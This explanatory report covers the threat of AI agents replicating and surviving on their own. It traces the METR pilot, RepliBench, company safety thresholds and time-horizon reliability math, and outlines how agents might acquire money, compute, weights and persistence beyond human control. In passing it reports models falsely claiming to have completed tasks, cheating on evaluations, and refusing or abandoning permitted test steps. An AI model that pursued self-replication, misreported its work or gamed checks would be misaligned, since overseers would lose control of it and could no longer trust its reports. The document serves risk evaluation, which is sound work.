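# Everyday Reliability and the Risk of AI Agents Surviving on Their Own

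## What an AI agent would need in order to survive on its own

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to get money and computing power, install copies of itself on other machines, and change its approach when something fails, all without human help. People who study the risks of advanced AI use it as a threat model, a detailed account of how harm could happen. In the usual version, an AI program finds a source of income, rents or seizes the computers it runs on, and keeps running after the people who started it have lost control of it or stopped paying attention.

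To survive on its own, an AI agent would need some impressive skills, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and some mundane ones, such as noticing that a web form did not go through, keeping an account usable, and continuing the same job the next week. An agent might lack either kind. The kind it gains last determines when it could survive on its own, and therefore which tests would give early warning.

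### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software connects it to tools, so that it can choose an action, see the result and choose again until it stops. This software, called the scaffold, passes information to the model, runs the actions the model writes out and stores its notes. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described this arrangement in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, for four agents they built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Their group, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, is now the non-profit METR.

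For example, if the task is to summarise a file called info.txt, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and the kinds of action it can take. The model may write a line of reasoning before it writes a command that prints the file. The scaffold runs the command on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and adds the command and its output to the prompt. The model then uses the updated prompt to write the summary and declares the task finished, which ends the run.

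This loop has two weaknesses on tasks longer than summarizing a file. First, the agent relies on the scaffold's record to remember what it has done, and in the simplest of the four agents, the scaffold dropped the earliest actions once the record grew too long for the model to read at one time. Such an agent can lose track of an account it opened that morning. Second, the loop doesn't check the work, so if the model outputs that the task is done, the run ends even if nothing has happened.

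### The 2023 definition

Kinniment and colleagues call a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

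Earning money, renting servers and installing files on them are tasks that an agent can complete, and some of them require real technical knowledge. Recognising that a strategy has failed is an everyday skill, like calling the shop when a parcel hasn't come and trying the card company if the shop doesn't answer. An agent needs this skill throughout the other tasks, because looking for customers, renting a server and copying files can all go wrong.

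The words "to the extent that" make ARA a matter of degree. The definition gives cybercrime and freelance work only as examples of how an agent might earn money, so an agent with no hacking skill could still qualify. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Fudan University, 2025) contrasts ARC Evals' version with Anthropic's, which covers a model's ability to make progress towards gathering resources, exploiting flaws in software, deceiving people and surviving without human intervention. Anthropic's version therefore makes offensive skill part of the ability itself. The disagreement about which skill comes last is thus partly about which skills ARA includes.

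ARC Evals' list of requirements does not include escaping from a developer, for example by breaking out of a guarded data centre. Kinniment and colleagues left it out because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody leaked or stole a model's weights. In that case the model already has access to its weights, and whoever has them can train it further to develop abilities it lacks. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

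*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a variant that also removes the need for the agent to have its own copy of a model. The agent sends requests over the internet to a commercial model, as any paying customer does, so it has no weights to steal, store or run. This is much less technically demanding, but the agent has to pay its bills and avoid attention to keep an account that the company can close.

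### Why uncontrolled copies worry people

Evaluators normally estimate the worst a model could do by assuming that it runs as one copy, for some hours, on a machine somebody can switch off. Kinniment and colleagues argue that these limits no longer hold once a system can multiply outside human control. Evaluators then have to consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could buy more copies or faster computation, train themselves further, and perhaps build more advanced successors. They might also work to improve at a specific dangerous skill, such as designing biological weapons. Even crimes that need little skill, such as blackmail or paying people to break the law, could do great damage at that scale. The argument applies whether a person released the system on purpose or it acted against its developer's intentions.

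An AI agent is most likely to fail at going from one copy to a million. A copy that earns less than it costs to run won't produce more copies, and neither will one that locks itself out of its only bank account in the first week. Kinniment and colleagues reasonably say only that copies could increase their numbers.

### How company thresholds have changed

The large AI developers publish frameworks that list the abilities that would lead them to tighten their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each included autonomous replication, or a broader category that contained it, in an early version. Each has since moved it out or reworded it.

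Google DeepMind's wording was the closest to the threat model. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) defined "Autonomy level 1" as the ability to acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company treated this as a misuse risk, reasoning that a model able to cover its own costs would let harmful activity grow without the usual limit of resources. Nine months later, in version 2, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the autonomy domain with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concern a model's capacity to undermine human control. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026. In that version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the lower of the two levels is now called "Stealth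 and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it when it can find out and use the details of its deployment, and get round basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control. Being able to rent servers is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching this level.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, used replication abilities as a trigger for its stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The company tested with an earlier warning line, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another LessWrong post, quotes from an Anthropic evaluation report. A model crossed the line if it reached an aggregate success rate of at least 50% on five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts was enough for it to qualify on a task. The post concludes that Anthropic never claimed these five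 tasks stood for the replication threshold. One success in ten is good evidence that a model can sometimes do a task, which is what a warning line is for, but an agent surviving on its own would have to do recurring tasks, such as paying rent, much more reliably.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer bring in stricter safeguards automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and it now believed that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) also conceded, on its web page of policy changes, that its latest autonomy tests had departed from the placeholder tasks named in the policy. A critic on LessWrong,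 in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, called the downgrade unsettling and complained that the company had not explained it. The complaint has some force, since the changelog does not explain why Anthropic changed its mind. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for sabotage by misaligned AI systems in positions of trust, chiefly inside AI companies. None covers a system that supports itself outside those companies.

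OpenAI released its framework in late 2023 and at first placed replication in a category named "Model Autonomy", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, split that category. Self-improvement stayed among the Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold, because it judged the threat model not yet mature enough. OpenAI's definition is also much narrower than the one from 2023. The system must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must do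 so without using abilities that belong to another Tracked Category. An agent that survived through advanced hacking would therefore fall under cybersecurity, while the ARA category covers agents that cause harm by more ordinary means.

Anthropic's reason concerns how much harm the early levels of replication ability would do, and OpenAI's concerns how well anyone understands the threat. Neither reason is a finding that models cannot replicate. The three companies still track expertise most closely, in weapons design, cyberattack and AI research. If everyday reliability turned out to be what agents lack, these thresholds would be a poor way to detect when they gain it.

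### The claim in two versions

The weak version of the claim about everyday skills is that an agent needs them to survive on its own. However well it programs or hacks, it will not last if it cannot tell that a payment has bounced. The strong version is that everyday skills will be the last to become good enough. An ability that requires several skills is possible only once the slowest to develop, called the gating skill, is ready. On the strong version, agents will be good enough at hacking, coding and planning while they still fail at routine tasks, so progress on routine tasks will determine when they can survive on their own.

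As a general statement, the weak version is close to true by definition, because ARC Evals included recognising failure in its definition of ARA. It is less certain for any particular everyday skill, because an agent can find a substitute. An agent that seizes computers doesn't need to rent them or fill in forms, and one with money can pay a person to open an account. A programmer can also build part of the skill into the scaffold, for instance by having it confirm that a file exists before the agent moves on. Kinniment and colleagues expected better scaffolds to help, because their agents' limits often came from repetition and hallucination (stating false things as fact), which can be sensitive to how the scaffold presents a question. If that is right, a few months of routine engineering could remove an everyday weakness without a new model.

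Evidence for the weak version would be runs in which capable agents fail through trivial slips, then succeed when a person steps in only at those points. An agent that completed the whole chain while still scoring badly on everyday tests would count against it. The strong version needs more evidence, because it predicts that agents will pass the specialist steps first, the everyday ones later, and the full chain soon after that. It would be wrong if agents completed the full chain while their routine performance was still poor, if the last step they mastered was a specialist one, or if they became dependable at routine matters and still could not support themselves.

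### Other candidates for the last barrier

That last possibility is plausible because at least five other things could be the main obstacle. The first is hacking skill, if Anthropic's reading is right or if renting computers proves impractical and an agent has to take them. The second is the cost of computing power, since a strong model needs expensive hardware and the agent must earn more than the hardware costs. The third is competition, which could reduce those earnings, because a rogue agent selling freelance work competes with people and with lawful AI services that have no need to hide. The fourth is that banks, cloud companies, platforms and the police can close accounts and shut down machines. The fifth is that an AI system may have no tendency to try to survive on its own.

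Some invented figures illustrate how the first four interact with everyday skill. Suppose a copy earns $300 a month after paying for its own computing, and setting up a successor costs $600. It must then last two months to replace itself. If the average copy makes a fatal mistake after one month, each sets up half a successor on average and the line dies out. If the average copy lasts six months, each sets up three and the numbers grow. Costly hardware and competition reduce the $300, defenders shorten a copy's life, and everyday skill lengthens it. Successfully breaking into other computers could remove the computing bill.

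The same calculation raises a problem for the strong version. At $1,200 a month, a copy that lasts only one month still leaves two successors, so a careless agent can spread if its margins are high enough. There is therefore no fixed threshold for how reliable an agent must be at everyday tasks, because it depends on prices and on how hard people are trying to stop the agent. The strong version is most plausible where margins are thin and defenders are alert.

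An agent's lack of any tendency to try is a different kind of barrier, because it can keep the process from starting at all. ARC Evals wanted to measure ability rather than inclination, so its human overseers overrode the model when it refused a step. One careless person with access to a capable model could remove this barrier, and with open-weight models that person could be anyone. OpenAI's definition covers both systems that replicate on instruction and those that do so on their own initiative.

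Any one of the six barriers would be enough to keep self-sustaining agents from appearing in the wild, so the absence of such agents is hard to interpret. Experiments can separate the barriers by removing one and checking whether the agent gets past the others. The 2023 tests did this for accounts. The agents often failed to sign up for email and similar services, so the testers gave them working credentials for most of the twelve tasks. The agents still completed only the easiest tasks. These results mostly concern what agents could do once a person had set up their accounts.

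## Tests of the separate steps, 2023 to 2025

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately gave the agents ready-made accounts. They wanted their twelve tasks to measure different abilities, so that a new model's gain in one ability would not raise every score at once. If every task had begun with opening an email account, an agent that couldn't open one would have failed all twelve. Giving each task its own starting point shows how far agents get with each step, but not which step would stop an agent that had to do everything itself.

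### Four agents, twelve tasks, 48 runs

The group built its four agents from three models. GPT-4-simple had the most basic scaffold, which let it run commands on its virtual machine and write down its reasoning. GPT-4-delegate could also search the web, use a browser and pass parts of a job to subagents, new instances of the same model that start with no record of the work so far. GPT-4-early-delegate used nearly the same scaffold with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had shared with outside testers before release. Claude-assistant used Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with much the same tools.

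The easiest of the twelve tasks was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder ones included making a phone call through an online calling service, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a photograph, installing an open model on a rented server, and making sure that the agent's own program would restart after a crash. Kinniment and colleagues rated the two hardest tasks as nearly as difficult as ARA. These were tricking a volunteer student into giving up a university password and retraining LLaMA, an open-weight model, to handle longer texts. The group was fairly confident that an agent able to replicate in the real world could solve most or all of the twelve. Failing many of them would therefore be good evidence that an agent could not yet replicate, but passing them would be much weaker evidence that it could.

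Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs, and a person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The testers set the models to produce the most repeatable output they could, so the pilot recorded whether an agent managed a task on one occasion. It did not measure reliability, meaning how often an agent succeeds when it repeats a task.

Human overseers watched the runs but mostly let the agents work alone, and they did not correct the agents' own mistakes. They checked actions that would affect the outside world and sometimes played the part of outsiders. In the password task, they redirected the agent's emails to themselves and answered as the student. They also repaired faults in the browsing tool and replaced refusals with formulaic text that contained no hints about the task. Claude-assistant needed many of these replacements because it objected even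 to using the login details the testers had supplied. The only other intervention was closing a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The agent tried other approaches and still failed.

### Success on the easiest tasks only

All four agents found the password in the files. Two made the phone call, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's ten most-read BBC articles, for a total of nine complete successes. Three more runs received partial credit. In two of them, the agent listed BBC headlines from the wrong part of the page. In the third, the agent rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code but didn't get the model to run. The other 36 runs failed, and no agent completed any of the eight harder tasks.

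Even the nine successes may slightly overstate the agents' abilities, because the group had developed its browsing tool while practising on four web chores, including the BBC list. A fairer test could only have lowered the scores, so the main conclusion, that the agents were far from capable of ARA, still holds.

The pilot also compared two versions of GPT-4. In the original version of their report, Kinniment and colleagues say the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release one. OpenAI had trained the model further between the two versions to make it more helpful and less harmful, not to improve replication. Ordinary product training may therefore raise these abilities as a side effect. The evidence is thin because it rests on one attempt per task, and the pre-release agent had a much shorter record of its past actions.

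### Two runs that failed

The first published transcript shows GPT-4-delegate trying to get the student's password, in more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. Early on, the agent asked a subagent to research the student without naming the university. The subagent researched a different person with the same name, and the agent wrote its email around that person's interests. The agent's imitation of the university's login page was so unconvincing that, by that point, the run could earn only partial credit under the marking rules.

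The agent still had to find a company to host the page. The testers had put a working email account on its machine, but it tried to sign up with the placeholder address "aiassistant@example.com". A security check deterred it at the first company. At the second, it repeatedly clicked the wrong element, and the run ended there.

The second transcript shows Claude-assistant trying to make its scaffold restart within five minutes of any crash. The testers had put a simulated scaffold on the virtual machine, so the agent could not actually damage itself. The agent installed a scheduling program and wrote a script to restart the scaffold. But it never looked up where the scaffold was stored or how to start it, and it wrote a guessed location into the script. It then decided to test the script by stopping the scaffold, using a command that searched for a running program with "scaffolding" in its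 name and shut it down. Kinniment and colleagues note that the command would have ended the agent if a real scaffold had been on the machine.

If "everyday" means what most office workers find easy, the errors in the two runs sort as follows.

| What went wrong | Skill that was missing |
|---|---|
| Researched a different person with the same name | Everyday: checking a name against one other detail |
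| Signed up with a placeholder address despite having a real account | Everyday: using what one has been given |
| Kept clicking the wrong element on a sign-up page | Everyday: noticing that nothing has changed |
| Produced an unconvincing login page | Expert: web development |
| Guessed where its own program was stored | Mixed: looking first is an everyday habit, but doing it here took some command-line knowledge |
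| Issued a command that would have stopped itself | Mixed: knowing what the command would match is technical, but not switching off the thing one depends on is common sense |

The security check belongs in neither group, since companies use such checks precisely to stop automated sign-ups.

The phishing run suggests that everyday errors caused most of the agents' failures. But it was chosen because it showed interesting abilities and limitations, so it isn't a random sample, and the outcomes of the other runs are a useful check. At least 13 of the 39 runs that fell short of completion involved an agent that got stuck or repeated something that wasn't working. Among the other failures, one agent looking for the number of votes cast in Austria's 2022 presidential election didn't scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the results were out. Another rented a server but didn't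 save the key file needed to access it. A third, asked to find two new employees of a company, reported names and email addresses that appeared nowhere on the company's website.

Other runs failed for reasons that would also have stopped most office workers. Two agents on the restart task scheduled their script correctly but never started the scheduling service. One agent, asked to count dogs, got stuck trying to build software from its source code, and another tried to train its own image-recognition model.

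Any such tally needs care because a run ends at its first fatal mistake, so an early everyday mistake leaves the later expert steps untested. None of the four agents got as far as retraining LLaMA: one gave up after setbacks, one got stuck in a loop in the browser, one couldn't launch a server, and one wrongly concluded that it could not create a key. The pilot therefore supports the weak version of the claim, that everyday skills are necessary, but doesn't show whether GPT-4 had the expert skills to do the retraining.

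The agents sometimes recovered from errors, especially when an error message was informative. On the phone task, GPT-4-simple received a message that the command "python" did not exist, tried "python3" instead, and made the call. Claude-assistant received only a numeric error code meaning that the service had refused access. It concluded that the login details were invalid, although the error was in the code it had written, and stopped.

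Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get those versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to ARA without retraining them. They also warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, for example ones with a hundred times the effective computing power.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests the most capable AI models for risks to security and public safety. AISI's *RepliBench*, which AISI published on 22 April 2025, covers the separate steps of replication more systematically than the pilot. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, a technique from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the event to be feared, lists what would have to happen for it to occur, and splits each item again until every branch ends in something testable. For autonomous replication, AISI arrived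 at four domains:

- obtaining model weights, by getting them out of a controlled environment;
- replicating onto compute, meaning installing a working copy on a new system;
- obtaining resources, either money or computing power;
- persistence, which means keeping access to the new computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

These domains contain 20 task families, groups of related tasks that vary in difficulty. In one family, the agent must sign up for a cloud computing account and complete simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must copy a model's weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In a third, called Recursive Replication, the agent must install a working copy on other connected machines, and the copy must then do the same without help. The tasks run in a sealed test environment, with simulated versions of outside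 services wherever possible.

RepliBench and the 2023 definition of ARA divide the problem differently. AISI includes obtaining the weights, which ARC Evals deliberately left out. RepliBench has no domain for recognising failure, which ARC Evals made a separate requirement. Agents need that ability in nearly every task family, so the tests exercise it indirectly, but a low score alone doesn't show whether an agent lacked the technical knowledge or had it and failed to notice a mistake.

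### What "above 50%" means

AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variant of each. The scores are "pass@10", which by the usual convention is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

Pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is a generous measure. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which equals 0.5 when p is about 0.067. An agent that fails 14 times out of 15 would therefore score almost exactly 50%. AISI writes that the latest models "can reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". That may well be true of some task families, but a pass@10 score above 50% is not enough to show it.

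The measure counts one success in ten, as Anthropic's old warning line did, which suits a test meant to give early warning. For an agent living on its own, the value of ten attempts depends on how much damage a failure does. It can easily fill in a sign-up form again, but if it corrupts its only set of notes or loses the key to its server, it may not get a second attempt.

### Strong at buying computers, weak at keeping copies running

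The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a suitably sized machine and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, and AISI expected this to keep them out of the traditional financial system unless a person helped. They also struggled to set up robust, lasting copies from scratch and to get model weights past the more realistic defences.

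Feedback is a plausible explanation for the profile. A cloud company designs its website so that customers can complete a purchase, with visible choices and a page that shows straight away whether an order went through. A lasting deployment provides much less feedback. The copy may start up properly and then fail when the machine restarts or a connection drops, and no page will show that the work is unfinished. All four agents had failed at a small version of this problem in 2023, when they tried to make their own program restart after a crash.

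These results fit poorly with the strong version of the claim about everyday skills, which predicts that agents will master the specialist steps first. In 2025 the models were good at signing up, choosing and paying, which many adults do routinely. Two of their main weaknesses, building a robust network of copies and defeating the security around model weights, are work for system administrators and hackers. Most adults pass identity checks easily, but because they have a face and a passport rather than through skill, so an agent that fails one is facing a barrier that institutions put up on purpose.

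There are two caveats to this. RepliBench tests everyday steps on simulated services, which lack many of the obstacles of real ones. A robust deployment also takes both specialist knowledge and everyday care, such as checking that the copy is still running, and the scores don't measure the two separately.

AISI's low scores are also harder to interpret because of how some models behaved. Some claimed to have completed a task without taking any action. Others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Still others submitted incomplete solutions or ended their runs early despite instructions not to. Some of this is reluctance, which a determined user might train away, and in that case the scores understate what the models could do. But claiming to have finished a task without starting it also looks like an everyday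 failure, similar to when one of the 2023 agents narrated the steps of the phishing task without doing them. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell whether a model was reluctant or failed in this everyday way.

### The rise from 5% to 60%

In December 2025, AISI published its first overview of two years of testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

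These percentages use a stricter measure than pass@10. AISI ran each task ten times per model, took the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged over the tasks. A score of 60% means that a typical attempt was more likely to succeed than fail, which is a much stronger result than the one success in ten that pass@10 requires. The two sets of figures are not comparable, so the trend does not show a rise towards the "15 of 20" result.

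An average can still hide a model's lack of an essential skill. A model that succeeded 66% of the time on ten task families and never on the eleventh would score 60%, but it could not replicate at all if the eleventh were unavoidable. The breakdown by domain therefore matters more than the total. AISI's results for the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were similar to the spring results. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but they still struggled to install copies and maintain lasting access, even though two years of rapid progress had raised the average.

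The size of the rise is uncertain. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested later, updated versions and plotted them at the original release date, which makes the early models look better and the rise look slower than it was. The institute also says it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't always build a scaffold specifically for each test or give the model as much computing power as it could use. In its cyberattack tests, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points.

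### Why passing every step is not the same as completing the chain

AISI uses RepliBench to argue that if models cannot perform all the component tasks, they probably cannot replicate autonomously. A developer could include this inability argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. AISI adds the condition "under the model we are considering". Failure on one task rules out replication only if every workable route requires that task. An agent that rents access to a commercial model does not need to steal weights, and one that gets by on cryptocurrency may not need a bank.

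AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

One reason is that evaluators prepare the machine, accounts and instructions for each component test, whereas in a real chain the agent starts each step with whatever the previous step left behind, including unnoticed errors. In the 2023 pilot, one agent created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck trying to work out how to reach its login details. An evaluator who tested wallet creation and wallet use separately, supplying a working wallet for the second test, would have missed the problem.

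As AISI points out, the agent would also have to avoid detection while it carried out the steps in order. A component test that measures only whether an agent bought a server does not show whether it could do so without attracting the server company's attention. AISI also describes its replication tests as simplified versions of real-world actions, and says that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting.

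Two other results in the Trends Report suggest that models that can do some steps of a task may still fail to complete it. In biology, models could find and retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete a design, for example by joining the sequences in the wrong order. In one cyber range, a practice network on which agents attempt a long simulated attack, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three of nine stages, but success rates on the second and third remained low.

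The gap in hacking narrowed quickly. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The weakness in replication seen in late 2025 may not be permanent either, though skill at a simulated attack would not help an agent keep its accounts open for a month.

AISI's own figures don't yet show whether replication has followed the same path, because its blog lists no new RepliBench scores up to late October 2026. The nearest thing is SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026, which tests whether an agent can break out of the sealed environment it runs in. Other AISI findings from that year affect how to read the 2025 scores. The institute found that raising the limit on computing power changes what agents appear capable of, so tests with a low limit can miss real ability. In July it reported that models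 had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make scores too high. When AISI launched RepliBench, it named realistic end-to-end tests as a direction for future research, and other researchers have run experiments on the whole copying chain.

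## How errors add up over a long task, and when retries make up for them

An agent can be good at every step of a long task and still fail to complete it, because each step adds another chance of a fatal mistake. Retries work in the opposite direction, since an agent that usually fails at something will often succeed if it can keep trying. Similarly, a population of copies can grow even though many of them fail. How reliable an agent must be to survive on its own depends on which of these effects is stronger.

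### From one step to five hundred

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability (1 − e)^n. An agent with a 1% error rate finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) solves the same formula for task length. An agent that must succeed with probability q can handle a task of n = log(q) / log(1 − e) steps, which is close to −log(q)/e when e is small. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent can handle 69 steps at a 50% success rate and 22 steps at 80%. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle a task about ten times as long.

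If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r). Repairing nine mistakes in ten cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1%, which raises the chance of finishing 500 steps from 0.7% to 61%.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Error rate left over | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% |
| Half | 0.5% | 8% |
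| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 61% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01% | 95% |

In this arithmetic, an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes does as well as one that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. A developer could therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete either by improving its expert skills, so that it writes fewer wrong commands, or by getting it to check whether each command worked. This is why studies of how agents repair errors are important for predicting how they will do on long tasks.

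The formula simplifies real tasks, where some steps are much harder than others, some mistakes are harmless, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely. It is also unclear what counts as a step, since filling in a form could be one step or thirty. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's measure is the time horizon. In their paper introducing it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and research engineering. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest took up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks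 they had to estimate the length themselves. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The two fitted values for each agent are h, its 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon ranged from two seconds for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for its o3, and it had doubled roughly every seven months.

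METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that an agent with a five-hour horizon can replace five hours of human labour half the time. This does not mean the agent can work alone for five hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are also self-contained, and none requires the agent to remember a bill due next month. Even a very long horizon is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent could look after itself for weeks.

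Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied the method to visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen), it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. This gives some support to the idea that everyday skills lag behind expert ones, because people open accounts and pay bills this way. But an agent can often do the same things by sending commands, without seeing the screen.

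### Ord's half-life

A 50% horizon of one hour does not show how often the agent would succeed at a two-hour or ten-minute task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent's chance of a run-ending failure in the next minute of work is the same however much it has already done. Minutes are measured by how long the work would take a human, not how long it takes the agent.

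Under this assumption, the chance of success falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. The agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent with an 80% chance on one stretch of work has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, on three such stretches in a row, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 0.32).

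The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. Ord calculated that the 90% horizon would be a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, agents would complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they do so with 50% reliability.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he didn't run a formal statistical test. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

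People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts only 0.4%. Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%, so the gap is much larger than he said. He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, and that the pattern might also come from combining people of different abilities in one curve.

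### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's measurements show a wider gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons than Ord predicted. His prediction was that the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. The gap was much wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces METR's announcement, which put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon. A constant hazard would have given 93 minutes.

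According to METR, Opus 4.5's success curve was flatter because the model did unusually well on the longer tasks. A comment on the same post said that it succeeded on only about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but on about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Another comment pointed out that the two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly about cybersecurity, and that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The wide gap could therefore come partly from the mix of tasks, so it isn't clear evidence that everyday reliability had fallen behind.

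The way METR calculates the two horizons adds to the problem. Its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy tasks and the hard ones separately. As METR acknowledges, improving on hard tasks may flatten the whole curve and so lower an agent's 80% horizon, even if the agent does no worse on any task.

The 50% figure is uncertain too. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the model's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, so the researchers had to estimate the length of the others. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported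 that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Statisticians outside METR have also questioned what short horizons mean. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI systems. They found that tasks in METR's suite that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A small change in ability could therefore move a horizon from one end of this range to the other. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes is within the range.

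Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, went further and claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a randomly chosen task will sometimes be much harder than average. At an 80% target, the hard tasks lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. When Moss allowed for this variation, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from METR's published figure of about 15 minutes to less than a minute.

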